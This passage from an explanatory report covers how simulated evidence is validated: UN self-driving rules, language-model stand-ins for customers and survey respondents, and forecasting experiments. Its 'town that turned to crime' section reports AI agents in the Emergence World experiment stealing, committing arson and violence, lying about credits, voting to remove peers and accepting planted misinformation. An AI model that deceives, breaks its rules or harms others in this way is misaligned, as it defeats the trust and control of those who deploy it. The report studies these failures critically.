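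The draft of the 2026 rules went into similar detail. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, supported the rules overall but called the simulation requirements extremely prescriptive. It objected particularly to documenting the qualifications of individual employees who work on the simulator. In its view, authorities should judge whether the simulator's output is credible. Qualified staff don't guarantee an accurate simulator, but the way they set it up and interpret its output does affect the result.

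The Alliance also complained that the draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer can't know when it has done enough. This is a real difficulty. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that practitioners still struggle to decide whether their evidence is comprehensive and convincing enough. But a single threshold for all simulators would make little sense, since a simulator for motorway lane-keeping and one for busy crossings have to get different things right.

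### Assessment and monitoring after release

Under the draft, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess its test environments and review the safety case. They may also run their own confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, these tests can be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities. An authority that reruns a test in the manufacturer's own simulator can check whether the manufacturer reported the result correctly, but not whether the simulated brakes perform better than real ones.

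The manufacturer's choice of scenarios may also be a weak point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal by SAE, an engineering standards organization, to let assessors identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests. For example, an assessor could ask what the car does when highway patrol cars block the road.

Manufacturers have to keep monitoring their cars after release. Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Engineers can also use these reports to test the simulator. If a car fails in a situation it passed in simulation, they can recreate the real conditions, find the simulator's error and reconsider other passes that may depend on the same error.

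Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven, because a count of crashes means little without them. It also asks for context, such as whether the car was outside the conditions it was designed for and whether a remote operator was helping. The carmakers worry about too much reporting and point out that a threshold of "medical attention" could cover somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. But collecting only reports of serious injuries would miss events like the freeway closures, which caused none.

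The rules will take time to have an effect. UN News expected them to enter into force within about a month of adoption, but *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives January 2027 for Regulation No. 185. The later date fits the treaty procedure better, which gives countries six months to object. Each country still has to decide how much of the technical regulation to put into its own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains for the US. Guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide could follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

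### Do simulated miles count as proof?

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models will lead to deaths. She argues that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that too little testing is done. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth is if one AI system tests another. He considers simulation essential for teaching cars to drive, but says even the best simulators can't anticipate every hazard.

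*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), explains how an error can go unnoticed when a developer trains and tests a car in the same world model. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, the car may learn to drive too fast, yet it still gets a good score in the test.

Suppose the model gives a wet road a friction coefficient of 0.6, while the real value is 0.4. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car needs 34 metres to stop in the simulation but 51 metres in reality. A car that has learned to brake 40 metres before an obstacle passes every simulated test, but on the real road it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. A few real braking tests on a wet track would expose the error, but more simulated miles would not, because they would use the same friction value.

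The brief argues that regulators should therefore check the learned environment itself, as well as what an AI system produces and what it may do. It finds no existing benchmark good enough to judge a world model for safety-critical use. Until better methods exist, it recommends that existing safety regimes keep requiring rigorous field tests. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* adds that whoever deploys a system should validate the environment for its intended use before trusting the system.

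The best argument for accepting simulated evidence is that some questions can't practically be answered any other way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simulation is often the only way to test rare and dangerous situations at scale. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. No company could repeat those crashes with real people. Requiring road tests instead would mean either waiting for years or discovering the dangers when passengers and pedestrians are hurt.

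Road miles have limits as evidence too. A million miles driven in dry weather are weak evidence of how a car will perform in snow, and a record from last year's software may not apply to this year's. A regulator who rejected all simulated evidence would often have to rely on real-world evidence about a somewhat different car or different conditions.

If engineers can reproduce a simulated failure on a track, the car has a fault, however inaccurate the simulator is otherwise. How far a simulated pass can be trusted depends on the evidence that such passes hold in reality. Cummings's objection is therefore strongest when a company validates its world model with more generated data, and weaker when the same situation has been tested both in simulation and in reality. The UN rules take a reasonable middle position by accepting simulation as part of the evidence, though their effectiveness will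 depend largely on how strictly authorities assess the simulations.

The Alliance argues that no country has the expertise to review safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. Consumer Reports warns, however, that without independent review a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". Zhang and colleagues see another obstacle to assessment. The most useful simulator for a particular car is often the manufacturer's own, because it contains private details about the sensors and known faults. An agency that buys a self-driving shuttle may then be unable to tell a reliable vehicle from one that does well only in conditions the seller picked. The researchers therefore want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests.

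## Simulated people and societies

The effects of many plans depend on how people react to them. If a city raises bus fares by 10%, its revenue depends on how many passengers switch to cars, which can't be predicted from a model of the buses alone. Simulated pedestrians in a driving test only have to move plausibly for a few seconds, but a simulated passenger needs a budget, habits and opinions, so researchers ask language models to play such people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulated how Canadian adults would judge their country's AI strategy, lists earlier uses, including testing vaccination campaigns and introducing a basic income in a simulated society of more than 10,000 agents.

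### Simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues had the same agent, GPT-5.2, serve 451 people and 31 simulated users played by language models. The 165 tasks came from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which users make requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. Both the people and the language models played customers from written instructions.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and the highest rate was 77.8%, 14 points above the rate with people. That figure is probably partly luck, since it is the highest of 31 results, but the agent clearly tended to do better with these models than with people.

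Simulated customers make the agent's work easier by volunteering information. One may open with a full name, email address and order number, while a real customer may give only a first name and wait to be asked. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. People also complained more when something went wrong.

The agent succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following their instructions, so a harsher simulator isn't necessarily more realistic. The team also gave GPT-5-mini descriptions of real customers' habits. Some of the model's habits became more lifelike, but the average error in the agent's success rate, across tasks grouped by difficulty, rose from 18 to 29 points.

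The benchmark's scoring also had problems. It checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successes, and that a third of those it marked as successes were failures or only partial successes.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user changed an AI agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so an average could hide both errors. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

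Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing a role, so they had less reason to pressure the agent than Project Vend's real customers, who could get free goods. The human trials also used only one agent, so they don't show whether simulated users would rank several agents as people do. The team recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

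### Simulated survey participants

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and views. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the survey, games and experiments two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

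The model then received one person's interview transcript and predicted that person's survey answers. The study's first version became known for the result that these predictions were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. The current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these figures:

| What the model knew | Survey answers it got right | Spread of answers, relative to people's | Median exaggeration of experimental effects |
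|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.70 | 8.2 times |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.87 | 4.9 times |
| (The people themselves, two weeks later) | 79.5% | | |

With the interview alone, the model got 69.4% right, which is 87% of the participants' own consistency. That is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer gets 59.3% right, or 75% of their consistency. The interview closes half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, and the interview and survey together close two thirds. These are still real gains, while knowing only a person's demographic group hardly improves on the baseline.

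The narrow spread matters most for minority views. Suppose opinions on a new tax follow a normal distribution and 10% of people are strongly opposed. If the simulated spread is 0.70 of the real one, only about 3% of the simulated people will be strongly opposed, or 7% if the ratio is 0.87. A government relying on the simulation could easily overlook a group that would protest. Simulated opinions also followed political ideology more closely than real ones did.

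Interviews didn't help with the economic games. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been about as accurate as the simulation, whose players leaned too far towards maximizing earnings. This is a warning for anyone simulating a tax or a fare rise, where spending behavior matters more than survey answers.

Comparison with simpler methods also matters when simulating groups of people. The method in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On held-out questions from familiar surveys, its predicted shares of answers had a total variation distance of 0.045 from the real ones. Assuming that every group answers like the whole country gave a distance of 0.056.

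### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulated people can match a real population's opinions and still respond differently when a policy changes. If 60% of both simulated and real people support a carbon tax, that doesn't show whether the same share of each group would change their minds if the government returned the money to households. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

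Researchers can check simulated people directly against the results of real experiments. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. They compared, for example, the simulated answers of people who had and hadn't seen a message, and took the difference as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results.

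In the later version, published in Nature, the predicted effects were about twice the real size, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology explains. The method is therefore better at picking the most effective message than at predicting how much it will achieve. This matters when researchers use the predictions to plan experiments, because the number of participants needed is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect divided by the spread of the answers. Researchers who rely on a predicted effect twice the real size will recruit a quarter of the people they need. With Park and colleagues' factor of 4.9, they would recruit about 1/24.

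The exaggeration varies so much between studies that dividing every prediction by two would not reliably correct it. In Park and colleagues' fifth experiment, people showed no significant effect, while simulations based on demographics showed a significant positive effect and those based on survey answers showed a significant negative one. Simulated and real effects still had a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments, but with so few experiments the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99.

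Questions about who reacts, and under what conditions, are harder to answer with simulated people. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a fare rise might hardly affect commuters but keep pensioners at home.

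Asking a model to predict a study's result may work better than having it play the participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, most of them randomized trials. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

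These forecasts were also nearly the right size. The line of best fit between predicted and real effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Vivalt's models are newer than GPT-4 and the studies differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that role-playing causes the exaggeration. But a planner who only needs the size of an effect has little reason to simulate a thousand people first.

### A town that turned to crime

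Agents in a simulated society can talk, trade and remember, whereas survey respondents don't hear each other's answers. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a small simulated town called Smallville, and 100 people judged how believable its inhabitants' interview answers were. Believability is a weak test of whether agents behave like real people, because fictional characters can also be believable.

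In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a harsher town for 15 days. Their company, Emergence AI, builds agent systems for businesses. Each copy had ten agents, more than 40 places and over 120 tools. The agents could read real news, write diaries and vote on laws. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools let agents steal, punch each other and burn down buildings.

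Only the language model differed between the towns. The counts of crimes in the first four come from the paper and from Euronews (2026):

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | over 680 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
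| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | 7 |

GPT-5-mini's agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive. Claude's agents committed no crimes and passed 32 new constitutional articles, but they told the largest number of confirmed lies to get credits from each other, partly because they lived longer. Grok's agents lied about as often per agent per day. In the mixed town, one agent voted to remove itself and its partner after both had committed arson.

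Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, draws a stronger conclusion than the paper does. He told Verdict that no amount of safeguards within the models can keep such agents predictable over time. The paper calls its findings illustrations and makes no causal claims about the models. It reports one representative run per town, though repeated runs had the same general outcome. The experiments used cheap versions of the models.

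There is reason to take the results seriously, because these were real models and companies do let agents run for weeks with memory and tools. Many agents broke rules they had received in three separate places. But an agent that punches a neighbour in a virtual town may be treating it as a game, and the same model might never delete a colleague's files. Ten agents that react to each other are also closer to one trial than to ten independent ones. Nobody has yet compared these crime rates with what the same models do in comparable real work, so it seems fairest to treat the results as a list of possible failures.

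The evidence that agents corrupt each other is mixed. Grok's agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when among themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed town, so living with other models' agents seems to have improved their behavior. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, and this is very weak evidence of bad influence. A second experiment in September 2026 added phishing attacks and misinformation. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

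The experiment is of very little use for predicting human behaviour, because the same town with the same roles had anywhere from no crimes to over 680, depending on the model. If a city simulated its residents this way, the results would mostly reflect its choice of model.

### Past events the model may remember

After a city raises its transit fares, it can count the passengers who left, but it can't tell how many would have left anyway. An experiment can estimate that number by exempting randomly chosen passengers from the increase. Nobody can do the same with a national currency or an election, because the whole country shares it. A simulated society can be run both with and without a change, but only the run that matches what really happened can be checked against real records.

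Researchers can still simulate past events and compare the results with what happened, but the language model was probably trained on text about those events. If simulated savers empty their accounts in the same week of 2008 as real savers did, the model may only be repeating that text. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns of this and adds that agents tend to become more alike in long runs.

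The same doubt applies to some predictions of experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments. The experiments came from well-known economics literature, so the model could have seen many of the results. Accuracy was lower on topics such as ethnicity and social norms.

Vivalt guarded against leakage by using only papers whose results first appeared after each model's training data ended. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for these papers, but recalled some from papers Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. The Nature study made a similar check, and its correlations remained high for experiments not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. Leakage therefore can't explain all the models' success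 in predicting experimental results.

This safeguard quickly runs out of cases. Vivalt had 36 papers for models with older training data but only 21 for the newest. There may be no new bank run or revolution between a model's release and its replacement. Researchers could instead take an old case and change the names, dates and other details that don't affect the outcome. If the forecast gets much worse, the model was probably relying on memory. A forecast that stays accurate doesn't rule this out, because the model may recognize the case despite the changes.

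### Forecasts that change behaviour

A storm takes the same path whether or not anyone predicts it, but people read forecasts about themselves. Suppose 80% of drivers would take the motorway on a holiday morning, and a simulation correctly predicts this. The road authority publishes the forecast, and some drivers choose another route to avoid the traffic. If the share who still take the motorway after a forecast of p is

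0.9 − 0.5p

then only 50% take it. The forecast looks wrong by 30 points, although the simulation was right about what would have happened without it.

A forecast of 60% would have come true, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in how people react. To find it, the simulator has to predict how people will react to the forecast, including how much they will trust it.

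A prediction that causes its own outcome is more dangerous for validation than one that prevents it. If a simulation wrongly predicts that a healthy bank will fail, savers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1948 as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Comparing the prediction with the outcome would then count the simulation as correct, even though it was wrong about the bank's health.

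Researchers can avoid both problems by registering a forecast and keeping it sealed until the outcome is known. That doesn't work if somebody acts on the forecast. If the city cancels its fare rise because the simulation predicts that too many passengers would leave, nobody will find out whether they would have left.

### Uses the evidence supports

Simulated people are useful for trying out a questionnaire, choosing which of 20 messages to test on real people, or finding conversations that an agent handles badly. In each case, a mistake costs little because people check the result afterwards. Bickley also points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. (The same ability has harmful uses. The Nature study tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off vaccination.)

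To estimate the size of an effect, researchers can combine results from a few real participants with many language model predictions, much as Badithela and colleagues did with robot trials. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when this makes an experiment more precise and how to divide a budget between participants and predictions. They consider it unreliable to replace the participants altogether.

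The evidence doesn't support replacing a poll with simulated people, particularly on a new issue or for groups that write little online. It also doesn't support relying on a simulated society to predict how a law will affect a real one. Planners can still use such a simulation to look for reactions they hadn't thought of, such as passengers sharing one monthly ticket after a fare rise, and then ask real passengers whether they would do it.
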